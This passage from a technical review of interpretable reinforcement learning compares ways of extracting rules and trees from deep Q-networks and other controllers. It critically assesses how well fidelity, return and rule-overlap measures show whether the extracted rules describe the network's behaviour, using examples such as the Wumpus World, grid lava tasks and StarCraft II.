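Results from other comparisons are mixed. Ringer and Tokic report that a tree trained to imitate a simulated running robot's controller earned a return of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the controller itself. Their lunar lander tree beat its teacher by 233 to 149. A tree can outperform its teacher when the teacher is only partly trained, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) suggests this explanation for its own results. Returns can also fail to reflect practical problems. Al-Tamari and Kadour's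 tree balanced a pendulum reliably, but the force it applied switched back and forth so rapidly that it could wear out a real machine.

### Rules that add up to a Q-value

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, keep the learning method of a DQN but replace the network with rules. Each action has its own set of rules, and their weights add up to its Q-value:

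Q(s, a) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ is 1 if a rule's conditions hold and 0 if they don't, and β is the rule's weight. As in a DQN, the training examples come from a replay memory, and an older copy of the model computes the targets. The algorithm first builds a set of rules one at a time. It then improves the set repeatedly:

1. Delete the rule with the smallest weight, ignoring its sign.
2. Recalculate the weights of the remaining rules.
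3. Add the rule that best corrects the remaining error, and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling or the algorithm reaches a limit.

For example, when the mountain car is at position −0.3 and rolling left at a velocity of −0.002, the following rules apply.

| Action | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | Position at least −0.346 | +3.124 |
| Push left | Position at least −0.395 and velocity at most −0.0005 | +1.585 |
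| Push left | Velocity between −0.006 and 0.009 | −8.350 |
| Push right | Velocity at most 0 | −28.2 |

The three rules for pushing left contribute −3.64 in total, while the one rule for pushing right contributes −28.2. On these rules alone, the car should push left, in the direction it is already rolling. A reader can see which conditions produced the difference.

Single rules are still easy to misread. Yang and colleagues interpret the weight of −8.350 as a penalty for pushing left while the car moves forward, but the rule also covers a car rolling slowly left. A similar rule lowers the score for doing nothing at low speed. Both weights may reflect only that a slow car is far from reaching the flag, whatever it does next. A reader therefore has to compare the total scores of all actions instead of judging each rule by its sign.

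The table compares the rules with a DQN and with a lookup table that stores a separate Q-value for every state and action. The ensembles had ten rules, and the scores are averages over ten runs. Postman is a delivery task on a grid.

| Task | Rules | DQN | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −147.65 | −147.51 | −148.99 |
| Cliff walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 3.27 | 10.60 |
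| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 | 34.25 | 22.95 | 34.83 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 | 32.51 | 33.84 | 35.75 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 | 28.60 | 27.26 | 28.23 |

The rules roughly match or beat the DQN on every task except Taxi, where the controller has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Yang and colleagues attribute that failure to the fixed number of rules. But the lookup table does about as well as the DQN or better on every task, so these tasks hardly need a neural network. The mountain car DQN is also a weak baseline, because it takes about 148 steps to reach the flag, while the DQN that Engelhardt and colleagues used as a teacher took 101.

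### Logic rules from a trainable network

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a network that engineers can convert into logic rules. Its units behave like the logical operations AND and OR. An input of 1 means true and −1 means false, and each unit computes

tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β)

where tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The offset β depends on the weights. For an AND unit, it is the largest weight minus the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. With two weights of 6, β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 and the output is almost exactly 1. If only one is true, the sum is −6 and the output is close to −1. An OR unit uses the opposite offset, +6, so one true input is enough.

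The weights can take any value during training, so the network can learn from rewards with PPO. After training, the algorithm removes connections that make no difference and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. Each unit then corresponds to a logic rule. Engineers can edit the rules and load them back into the network.

In one task, the controller had to walk down a corridor and open three doors. Out of 32 training runs, 26 produced a controller that could finish, and 25 of these were converted into rules that took the fewest possible steps. One rule operates a door when a closed door is directly ahead. The network had learned that condition on its own, and the algorithm had to find a description for it afterwards. Rules of this kind are hard to understand if their conditions are not described clearly.

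Conversion can also change the policy, because rounding gives weak and strong reasons the same weight. In blackjack, the share of games won fell from 42.2 to 40.8 percent after conversion. In the one corridor run that did not convert, the rounded network selected two actions at once.

Taxi was again the difficult case. Baugh and colleagues found no settings that let the logic network learn Taxi from rewards, so they trained an ordinary network and used it as a teacher. Part of the problem is the input, a single number that combines the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Moving the taxi by one row changes this number by 100. Rudin's claim about readable models depends on the variables being meaningful, which this combined number is not.

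### Trees that learn from rewards

An ordinary decision tree can't learn by gradient descent, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no decision at all. A differentiable decision tree avoids this by answering each question partly yes and partly no. For a weighted sum of inputs β·x, a threshold φ and a steepness α, the share of "yes" is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

With a steepness of 200, a velocity of 0.01 gives 88 percent yes and 12 percent no to the question of whether the velocity is above 0. The tree blends the outputs of both branches in these proportions, so every small change to a weight or threshold has some effect on the output.

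In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained differentiable decision trees with PPO. To make the trees readable, they kept only the variable with the largest weight in each question and replaced the gradual answer with a sharp threshold. They also fitted ordinary CART trees to the recorded choices of the best model for each task. The tasks included tracking spreading wildfires with two drones and fighting a small battle in the game StarCraft II.

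| Controller | Pole balancing | Lunar lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Differentiable tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| The same tree, made readable | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| CART tree from recorded choices | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The readable tree clearly beats the network in the wildfire task, but in the lunar lander task, converting the tree to readable form erases all its gains. The readable tree also beats the CART tree on all four tasks. This is limited evidence against extraction, because Silva and colleagues fitted the CART trees only once, to a fixed set of records. Methods such as DAgger and VIPER were developed because fitting a tree this way tends to fail, and VIPER has matched its teacher at balancing a pole.

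A readable policy can be trained without converting a network into rules. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that uses PPO to directly train ordinary decision trees with hard splits on single variables, so people can read the trained policy itself. A policy trained this way isn't necessarily reliable. In one environment described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a SYMPOL tree failed until the researchers retrained it under randomly varied conditions.

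Most of this work uses PPO instead of the Q-learning behind DQNs. Silva and colleagues give a reason, based on their analysis of a four-state chain in which the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning had five thresholds at which the updates canceled out and training could stall, and only one of them was correct. A method that adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does, had one such threshold, at about 2.47.

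Xiao and colleagues used a differentiable tree in their eight-block maze. They present it as a way of extracting what their system, Neural Knowledge DNA, stores in a neural network, but the tree learns from the controller's experience rather than by imitating a finished network. The controller first explores at random, with a reward of 100 for reaching block 8 and −1 for any other step. The algorithm adjusts the tree using this experience, collects more with the tree's policy, and repeats the process until the controller finds the shortest route. It then converts the tree into yes-or-no questions.

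The maze is therefore a very small example of training a readable policy from the start. The final tree has six tests, each for whether the controller is in a particular block, and seven leaves, one for each block other than the goal.

### Explaining single decisions

Researchers who keep the network often explain one decision at a time. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. In the version that Annasamy and Sycara use, a program blurs a small region of the image and measures how much the Q-value changes:

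saliency = ½ (Q(blurred image, a) − Q(original image, a))²

If blurring a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man lowers an action's score from 20 to 14, the saliency is 18. It is also 18 if the score rises to 26, because squaring the change removes its sign. The map therefore shows that the ghost affects the score, but not whether it makes the action better or worse. The ghost may not affect the choice of action, since blurring it could change the scores of all actions equally. Rudin gives an example from image recognition in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one picture of a dog.

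LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. For the mountain car, the formula might show that the score for pushing right rises with velocity near the current state. The formula is usually linear, so it can mislead where the network's output curves sharply. It is a surrogate for the network, though only near one input, so Rudin's argument applies to it too.

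SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a network's output among its inputs by comparing the average output with the output when some or all of the inputs are known. In an invented example, the average score for pushing right is −70. It becomes −69 if only the position is known, −66 if only the velocity is known, and −63.4 if both are known. Velocity adds 4 if it is revealed before position and 5.6 if it is revealed after, so its contribution is the average, 4.8. By the same method, position contributes 1.8, and the two contributions add up to the full difference of 6.6.

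SHAP gives the direction and size of each input's effect, which a saliency map doesn't. SHAP still doesn't give the threshold at which the action would change. Each set of contributions also explains the score of only one action, so explaining why the network chose that action requires comparing at least two sets. Yang and colleagues object that explanations made after training are detached from the decision process, and that different tools can lead to different interpretations.

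### DQNs designed for inspection

Annasamy and Sycara changed the network itself to make it easier to inspect. For each action, their i-DQN stores 20 learned patterns, called keys, each with a fixed value between −25 and 25. It compares the current state with the keys and gives each key an attention weight, and the weights for an action add up to 1. The Q-value is the weighted sum of the keys' values. The weights can show risk that the Q-value alone does not. An action with half its weight on 25 and half on −25 has a Q-value of 0, as does one with all its weight on 0, but the first is riskier.

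The i-DQN can also turn its keys back into images, which are meant to show what the network looks for in general. These images were poor explanations. When Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing the game screen with the images, they matched the network's choice at most 31 percent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, where random guessing would match about 11 percent of the time. Training the network to produce clearer images roughly halved its score.

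The images still helped reveal a fault. They showed yellow blobs in many places, which suggested that the network had memorized Pac-Man's positions. To test this, the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path from training. The controller repeated its old moves and did not collect the pellet.

In *XDQN*, Kontogiannis and Vouros (2023) train a surrogate alongside the DQN instead of afterwards. A DQN normally computes its training targets with an older copy of itself. XDQN computes them with a set of decision trees, which it regularly refits to the network's latest Q-values. After training, engineers can discard the network and run the trees. They can also keep earlier versions of the trees to see how the policy developed.

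The task was to reduce congestion in Spanish airspace by delaying flights on the ground by up to ten minutes at a time. On three busy days in 2019, with more than 6,500 flights each, XDQN left 39, 6 and 7 congested spots, and a plain DQN left 38.4, 4.6 and 4.8. The trees chose the same action as the network in 82 to 91 percent of cases. But the paper defines performance as that of the network trained with the trees' targets, so these results don't show how well the trees would perform alone.

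XDQN's trees are also hard to read. They form a boosted ensemble, in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, and a tree can be up to 45 levels deep. Kontogiannis and Vouros acknowledge that this structure is difficult to explain, so they report how much each of the 81 inputs contributes to a score and compare the contributions for delaying a flight with those for not delaying it. For example, the delay a flight has already accumulated tends to count against delaying it further. Simpler trees with a linear formula in each leaf "completely failed to solve the task". The method does not require a fully trained teacher, but the experiments started from a network that had already trained on similar days, including two of the three test days.

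Rules give the thresholds at which the action changes, which saliency maps and input contributions don't. But this advantage depends on the rules being short and accurate. Input contributions may be more practical when a controller has 81 inputs and no small tree works for it.

### What the network is needed for

Training readable policies from the start often doesn't work. The fuzzy controllers of Gevaert and colleagues failed on all three tasks without a teacher, and Engelhardt and colleagues found no way to train good decision trees without one. *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (2024), a follow-up from Engelhardt's group, again used a DQN as the teacher, this time for a physical robot.

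Networks may often do better than trees because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more, as *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* notes. A small tree may therefore be able to represent a good policy that it could not have learned without a teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) explains that when all the questions in a tree change at once, a change near the top can disrupt everything below it. The paper's remedy is to build the tree in steps, still with a teacher. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) reports that earlier trees trained without a teacher were often large even for simple problems.

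The 2025 results show that a teacher is not always necessary. Yang and colleagues trained rules without one and matched a DQN on most of seven tasks, and Baugh and colleagues needed a teacher only for Taxi. Silva and colleagues' findings about Q-learning suggest that the earlier failures may be partly due to the training methods. But the 2025 successes were on small problems, and both methods struggled with Taxi. On the mountain car, Yang and colleagues' rules took about 148 steps to reach the goal, compared with about 107 for the single-question tree that Engelhardt and colleagues extracted from a DQN.

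The choice of remedy depends on whether the network is needed as a teacher, as the controller, or not at all. If a readable policy can learn the task directly from rewards, neither the network nor rule extraction is needed. This is the simplest solution, so engineers should try it first on tasks with few, meaningful inputs. The case for rule extraction is strongest when direct training fails but a small policy can imitate a network well. The network is then needed only as a teacher, and engineers can discard it once the small policy is trained, which also satisfies Rudin's main objection.

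If no readable policy performs well enough, as in Kohler and colleagues' experiments with Seaquest, the network still has to choose the actions. Extracted rules are then an alternative to saliency maps and SHAP for describing the network, and Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations applies to them in full.

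## Do the rules describe what the network does?

If a network stays in control and the extracted rules only describe it, the rules are accurate only where they choose the same action as the network. Researchers check this by counting how often the two agree, comparing their returns, or comparing one rule set with another. These methods can give conflicting results for the same rules.

### Measuring fidelity

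Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write the fidelity of a surrogate π̂ to its teacher π over N test states as

F = (1/N) Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ, so 930 matches in 1,000 states give a fidelity of 0.93.

The test states must be ones that the algorithm did not use to fit the rules. A tree with 1,000 leaves could give each of 1,000 recorded states its own leaf and have perfect fidelity on them, even if it did little better than chance in the states between them. Holding back whole runs for testing is safer than holding back a random fifth of the recorded steps, because consecutive steps are so alike that most randomly chosen test states would have a near copy in the training data.

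Even fresh runs may resemble the training runs more than the conditions users will meet. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* fitted decision trees to a controller that had to find a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid. The trees did well on that grid but scored zero on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids because their splits used absolute coordinates. A list of nine rules about relations between objects, also extracted on the 8 × 8 grid, scored 0.947 and 0.988 on the other two.

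The right test states also depend on what the rules are for. If the rules are meant to explain the network, the states should come from the network's own runs, since those contain the choices that people want explained. If the rules are meant to replace the network, states from runs in which the rules choose the actions matter more.

A dominant action can inflate the fidelity figure, as in Soares and colleagues' driving experiment. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded an extreme case, a controller for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man that took the same action at every recorded step. A single rule that always chose that action would have perfect fidelity on those steps, so a fidelity figure should be reported with the percentage of steps on which the network took its most common action.

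### How small gaps add up

A fidelity of 70 percent sounds respectable for a single choice. If errors are independent, the chance that the rules predict every choice in a run of 13 steps is

0.7¹³ ≈ 0.0097

or about 1 percent. At a fidelity of 95 percent it is 51 percent, and at 99 percent it is 88 percent.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a rule that fails in one state tends to fail in similar ones. With the same fidelity, the rules could predict up to 70 percent of the runs completely if all the errors fell in the same runs, or none if every run contained at least one error.

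Disagreements can also cost reward if the rules take over. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves a limit on the loss:

lost return ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and ε is the share of states visited by the teacher in which the rules disagree with it, with early steps counting more. At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000Rε. But every discounted return lies between −100R and 100R, so the returns of two controllers can never differ by more than 200R. The limit is therefore informative only if ε is below 1 percent.

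The paper tightens the guarantee by multiplying each disagreement by the reward it gives up, an idea related to VIPER's weighting of critical states. On a task with two rooms, a key and a door, this typically made the guarantee about 13,700 times tighter. Computing it required a list of all 16,944 reachable states, and engineers seldom have such a list.

### A test with known rules: the Wumpus World

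Researchers usually don't know a network's true rules, so they can't check the extracted rules against them. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) applied the same extraction method to three DQNs and to a controller they had programmed with explicit rules.

The task was the Wumpus World, a textbook puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid with three pits, a bar of gold and a monster called the Wumpus. The controller has to find the gold and climb out at its starting square. It senses a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the Wumpus, glitter on the gold's square, a bump when it hits a wall, and a scream when its only arrow kills the Wumpus. It can move forward, turn left or right, grab, climb or shoot.

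The logic controller stores what it sensed in each square and uses this to determine which squares are safe. The baseline DQN received 1,000 points for escaping with the gold and lost 1,000 for dying. For the explorative DQN, Pawlicki and colleagues raised the rewards for escaping and for entering new squares, and cut the penalty for dying to 100. The memory DQN had the same rewards but also received maps of past breezes, stenches and walls, which added 179 inputs.

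All four controllers played the same 10,000 random games, of which 1.87 percent were impossible to win. The last column shows how many extracted rules matched a rule extracted from the logic controller.

| Controller | Games won | Games survived | Average steps in a won game | Extracted rules | Matching rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline DQN | 31.54% | 71.74% | 12.85 | 12 | 4 |
| Explorative DQN | 38.03% | 78.98% | 13.99 | 12 | 5 |
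| Memory DQN | 45.22% | 85.15% | 15.39 | 13 | 7 |
| Logic controller | 50.75% | 100% | 22.85 | 9 | – |

The logic controller never died, but in about half of its games it ran out of squares it could prove safe. It then circled among squares it had already visited until it reached the 100-step limit.

#### What the trees recovered

Pawlicki and colleagues recorded each controller's choices, fitted a decision tree to 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. Each tree predicted about 70 percent of the test choices. Here are three of the rules, one each from the logic controller, the baseline DQN and the explorative DQN:

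- IF there is no bump and no breeze, and the controller is at the entrance with the gold, THEN climb.
- IF there is a stench, a bump and a breeze, THEN move forward.
- IF there is a breeze and a stench but no glitter, and the controller does not have the gold, THEN shoot.

The second rule makes the controller push against a wall it has just hit. The baseline DQN does this too, and turned away after only 83 of 2,030 recorded bumps.

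The trees probably fell short because the controllers' choices also depended on position or memory, so the controllers often chose different actions when the tree's inputs were identical. Tree size was probably not the limit, since seven yes-or-no inputs allow at most 128 combinations, and a tree up to 36 levels deep could separate nearly all of them.

The logic controller shows how this missing information affects the rules. Its program checks a fixed list of rules in order and uses the first one that applies. The table compares the program's main rules with the tree's.

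| Rule in the program | Rule in the tree |
|---|---|
| Climb if at the entrance with the gold | Recovered, with two extra conditions |
| Grab if there is glitter | Recovered, but split into three rules |
| Shoot if the Wumpus must be straight ahead | Missing |
| Turn if there is a wall ahead | Turn after a bump |
| Without the gold, move if the square ahead is safe and new | Away from the entrance, move if there is no bump, breeze, stench or glitter |

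The tree captures the rules that depend only on what the controller currently senses. It omits shooting because the controller shoots only after working out where the Wumpus is from earlier squares. The tree had no access to that memory, and for every combination of current inputs, another action was more common than shooting. Anyone relying on the extracted rules would conclude that this controller never shoots its arrow.

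Another extracted rule, which is worse, has the controller turn if it is at the entrance without the gold and there is no bump and no breeze. Every game begins this way, since the game never places a pit or the Wumpus next to the entrance. Turning changes none of these conditions, so a controller that followed the rules would turn on the spot forever, but the real controller wins half its games. A likely cause of the faulty rule is that games in which the controller got stuck lasted up to 100 steps and filled the record with turns.

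The rules extracted from the DQNs could not win either. Under the memory DQN's rules, the controller also turns endlessly at the entrance. Under the rules for the other two, it can leave, but once it turns in response to a danger, it keeps turning, so it can never carry the gold home. Rules can therefore be 70 percent accurate and still never complete the task. Pawlicki and colleagues call the rules a partial and possibly biased picture of the networks.

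#### Rules that contradict each other

Some of the rules printed for the memory DQN conflict. One makes the controller turn if there is no breeze, stench or glitter and it does not have the gold. Another has the same conditions plus a bump and makes it move forward, so both apply when those conditions hold after a bump. Two other rules conflict when the controller is carrying the gold through a quiet square. No rule covers a stench without a breeze or glitter.

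A single decision tree cannot produce contradictory rules, because every state follows exactly one path to one leaf, so the contradictions are almost certainly misprints. The list becomes a proper tree if the first rule applies to states with a stench but no breeze or glitter, and if one of the rules about carrying the gold applies to a controller without it. These corrections also change the average number of conditions per rule from 4.38 to the published 4.31. A reader who trusted the printed rules could easily blame the network for the contradictions.

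#### What it means for rules to match

To compare two rules, Pawlicki and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity of their conditions:

J(A, B) = conditions in both rules / conditions in at least one of them

For example, the explorative DQN has a rule to climb if there is no breeze and the controller is at the entrance with the gold. The logic controller's climbing rule has the same three conditions plus "no bump". The similarity is 3/4 = 0.75, which exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the rules match. The published totals fit the printed rules only if matching rules must also share the same action.

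This measure can match rules that never apply in the same state. Two of the logic controller's rules for grabbing the gold share four conditions, but one requires a stench and the other requires its absence. Their similarity is still 4/6 = 0.67.

Counting matches also gives every rule the same weight, however rarely it applies. In a quiet square away from the entrance, the rule in the logic controller's tree is to move forward. In the corrected tree for the memory DQN, the rule is to turn, unless the controller has just heard the Wumpus scream, when it is to move forward. The scream rule counts as one of the seven matches, although it covers a rare exception and the trees differ on the ordinary case, which is one of the most common situations in the game.

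Pawlicki and colleagues' results on larger grids contradict their conclusion that a closer match with the logic controller is associated with better performance.

| Grid | Matching rules of the memory DQN | Games won by the memory DQN | Games won by the logic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 7 of 15 | 43.66% | 49.99% |
| 5 × 5 | 12 of 16 | 27.60% | 55.58% |
| 6 × 6 | 15 of 17 | 19.36% | 60.53% |
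| 7 × 7 | 16 of 17 | 15.21% | 64.43% |

On the largest grid, nearly all the rules match, yet the memory DQN wins less than a quarter as many games as the logic controller. Part of the increase in matches may be due to the logic controller's tree growing from 7 to 13 rules, which gave each of the DQN's rules more candidates to match. The number of rules also varied between experiments on the same grid size. On the 4 × 4 grid, the logic controller had 9 rules in the main experiment and 7 in this one, while the memory DQN had 13 and 15.

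### Lava ahead, wall ahead

An overall figure can hide large differences between rules. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) reported separately how often a network's actions were consistent with each rule. They trained a Rainbow DQN to cross a 5 × 5 grid to a goal. Stepping into lava ended the episode with a penalty of 1. Over three training runs with 500 new test grids each, the network reached the goal 97 percent of the time, with an average return of 1.83 out of a possible 1.9.

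McCarthy and colleagues used a rule learner that produces ORs of ANDs, such as "IF there is lava ahead, OR there is a wall ahead AND the square on the left is empty, THEN turn". It favors rules that are accurate and short. Because it can only make yes-or-no predictions, they applied it twice, first to predict whether the controller would turn or move forward, and then to predict the direction of each turn.

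| Rule | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Lava ahead: turn | 0.99 |
| Wall ahead: turn | 0.58 |
| Wall on the left: turn right | 0.88 |
| Goal on the right: turn right | 1.00 |
| Lava ahead and diagonally ahead on the right: turn right | 0.85 |
| Lava ahead, diagonal square on the right empty, left square empty: turn right | 0.69 |

The rules predicted with 80 percent accuracy whether the controller would turn, but their F1 score was only 62 percent. This score combines the share of predicted turns that happened with the share of actual turns that the rules predicted. If the two shares were equal, the rules would miss 38 percent of the turns. These tests ran the DQN on new grids, but the paper does not mention a separate test set for the rules, so both figures may be too high.

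The rule about walls is sensible, but it describes the network poorly. In 42 percent of the cases with a wall directly ahead, the network moved forward into it. This is surprising given its nearly perfect average return. The network may have occasionally got stuck until the time limit, and a few such runs could account for a large share of the recorded collisions. Counting the runs with collisions, rather than the steps, would show whether the behavior is widespread.

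The network and the rules also received different inputs. The network processed an image of the whole grid. The rules used a hand-made description of the 3 × 2 block of squares in front of the controller, with each square labeled as lava, wall, goal or empty. If the network turned toward a goal on the far side of the grid, no rule about nearby squares could include that reason. A rule might instead link the turn to a wall that happened to be close.

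#### The missing 1 percent

The rule about lava agrees with the network in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% the network moved into the lava. Agreement that high would be excellent in most comparisons. Here, the disagreements are the cases that matter most, and a person who read only the rule would wrongly believe that the network always avoids lava.

Suppose the controller faces lava three times in a typical run and steps forward 1 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Then about 3 percent of runs (1 − 0.99³) end in lava. This equals the network's total failure rate, which also includes runs in which it got stuck. The missing 1 percent could therefore account for most of the network's failures.

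Ruling out such failures takes many more tests than measuring average fidelity. Engineers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the network breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 encounters. Ten thousand recorded steps are not enough if only a few hundred involve lava. McCarthy and colleagues suggest imposing the rule on the network as a constraint, which would change the network's behavior instead of describing it.

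### Fighters with a known style

Another way to test extracted rules is to train networks to behave differently and see whether the rules reveal the difference. Parham, de Lille and Cappart (2023), in *Explaining the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Association Rules*, used deep Q-learning to train three fighters for the video game Street Fighter II Turbo. All three received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. The balanced fighter also received a reward for hurting its opponent and a penalty for being hurt. Of these two, the defensive fighter received only the penalty and the aggressive fighter only the reward.

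Each fighter then played 10,000 games, which produced about 100,000 records of situations and actions. From these, Parham and colleagues extracted association rules, which identify conditions and actions that often occur together. They ranked the rules by lift:

lift = share of the action when the conditions hold / share of the action overall

If a fighter kicks in 2 percent of all steps but in 20 percent of the steps in which its opponent is close, the rule "IF the opponent is close, THEN kick" has a lift of 10. The table compares the five highest-ranked rules for the defensive and aggressive fighters. The conditions differ slightly between the two fighters, except in the rule for walking backward, which has the same conditions for both.

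| Action | Lift, defensive fighter | Lift, aggressive fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Hard punch from a crouch | 31.1 | 39.67 |
| Walk backward | 19.27 | 19.28 |
| Light punch from a crouch | 16.0 | 20.29 |
| Sit down | 7.03 | 3.96 |
| Jump and kick | 5.73 | 12.3 |

Parham and colleagues see the two styles in these rankings. All three attacks have a higher lift for the aggressive fighter, and walking backward drops from second to third place. But walking backward, which they cite as evidence of the defensive style, has practically the same lift for both fighters. The attack rules are also hard to compare because the aggressive fighter's rules have more conditions, and narrower conditions can raise the lift by themselves.

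Lift favors rare actions, so it is poorly suited to finding a fighter's style. If a fighter walked backward half the time, that action's lift could never exceed 2, since no action can have a share above 100 percent. A lift of 19.27 means the defensive fighter walked backward in at most 5.2 percent of its steps. A fighter's most typical habit may therefore never top the list.

The rules may also be wrong most of the time. Parham and colleagues kept any rule whose conditions and action occurred together in at least 1 percent of the records and whose action followed in at least 1 percent of the cases where the conditions held. Given these thresholds and the lift, the defensive fighter walked backward in somewhere between 19 and 100 percent of the situations covered by the rule. At the lower end, the rule would be wrong about four times in five. It would still usefully show a game designer that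 the situation makes walking backward more likely, but it would not describe what the fighter usually does there.

### When agreement and return diverge

Return is the usual measure for rules that run in place of the network, and researchers often report it for rules meant to explain the network too. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) show how little return depends on average agreement with the network. They extracted surrogates from a teacher that commanded eight marines in the strategy game StarCraft II. When their own method, FIPE, evaluates each new surrogate, it subtracts a penalty for departing from the teacher's choices. They tried it with trees, support vector machines, and nearest-neighbor models, which copy the action from the most similar recorded states.

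| Method and surrogate | Agreement with the teacher | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger, tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| FIPE, tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbor | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The first and last surrogates agree with the teacher almost equally often, yet one hardly ever wins and the other wins nearly 80% of its games, presumably because they make their mistakes in different states.

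Liu and colleagues argue that existing extraction methods are designed to increase reward at the expense of fidelity. This criticism fits VIPER better than DAgger, which doesn't account for how much reward a mistake loses. Fidelity can improve when a method is designed for it. In a smaller battle with three marines, FIPE's tree agreed with the teacher in 89.3 percent of cases, compared with 71.7 percent for DAgger and 66.0 percent for VIPER.

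Extracted rules can also score well while often choosing different actions from the network. In the Atari game Road Runner, Qian and Zhao fitted a tree that earned slightly more than its DQN teacher but chose the same action only 54.7 percent of the time. Engineers might want to run this tree, but it is a poor guide to the network because nearly half of its explanations would be for actions the network did not take. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, a set of formulas for the probability of each action agreed with a PPO teacher 82.9 percent of the time but played badly.

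The way Qian and Zhao chose their examples may have contributed to these results. They fitted each surrogate only to states near the boundary between two actions, using one state for each pair of actions. This gave 36 examples for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. In the follow-up, Qian and colleagues fitted the surrogates to every state the teacher visited in 1,000 runs, so that the surrogates would reflect its actual behavior.

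#### The same return with a different motion

Two controllers can behave differently even when their returns are identical. Al-Tamari and Kadour compared their pendulum tree with its teacher, a network trained with TD3, a method for continuously adjustable actions. The task awards one point for every step in which the pole stays up. Both controllers earned the maximum of 1,000 points in all 50 test runs.

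The network kept the pole almost still with small, smooth adjustments. The tree could apply only one fixed force per leaf, so it kept overshooting, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians to either side, but this must be an error, since a run ends if the pole tilts by more than about 0.21 radians.

The difference could not show up in the return, because the reward depended only on whether the pole stayed up. The usual fidelity measure, the share of identical actions, would not have helped either. With continuous forces, the tree and the network almost never choose exactly the same number, so even a very good imitation would score close to zero. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore used the average squared difference between the forces and the correlation between them. They call the correlation strong but give no figure. They noticed the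 swinging and the jerky force only by plotting the angle and the force over time.

### What each measure can establish

High fidelity on fresh runs means that the rules usually predict the network's choice in situations like those tested. Fidelity is the most relevant measure for an explanation, but an average does not show whether the exceptions are harmless or disastrous. High return shows that the rules can do the task under the tested conditions, but it is weak evidence that they describe the network. Rule overlap shows only that two lists use similar conditions. It can reveal something about two networks if each list describes its own network well, which the Wumpus World trees did not.

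Users would learn more from each rule's agreement rate, and the number of cases behind it, than from the agreement rate of the whole rule set. A doctor who sees a rule next to a suggested dose needs to know how often that rule matched the network, and whether that figure comes from 20 patients or 2,000. Knowing that the whole rule set matches the network in 95 percent of patient states helps her little. McCarthy and colleagues' table gives the first of these numbers, the agreement rate, for each rule, so readers can distinguish a rule that the network nearly always follows from one that it breaks in two cases out of five.

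## Do the rules say why an action was chosen?

Extracted rules can match a network's choices well without fully explaining why it made them. Someone who asks "Why did the car push left?" may want to know in which situations the network pushes left (the condition), what in the input made it push left (the cause), or what pushing left achieves (the purpose). An extracted rule always gives a condition. It gives the cause only if the network relies on the same features as the rule, and it leaves out the purpose.

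### Condition, cause and purpose

The six-rule tree for the mountain car includes this rule: IF the car is to the right of −0.415 and rolling right no faster than 0.0132, THEN push left. If the rule has high fidelity, a user can use it to predict when the network will push left.

The cause of an action is harder to establish. The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behavior that merely fits a rule from behavior that the rule guides. The extracted rules guide the car if the tree controls it, but they only fit its behavior if the network does. McCarthy and colleagues take the high accuracy of their rules as a sign that their DQN follows consistent rules. But accuracy shows only that the rules fit the network's behavior, and the rules did not use the same inputs as the network.

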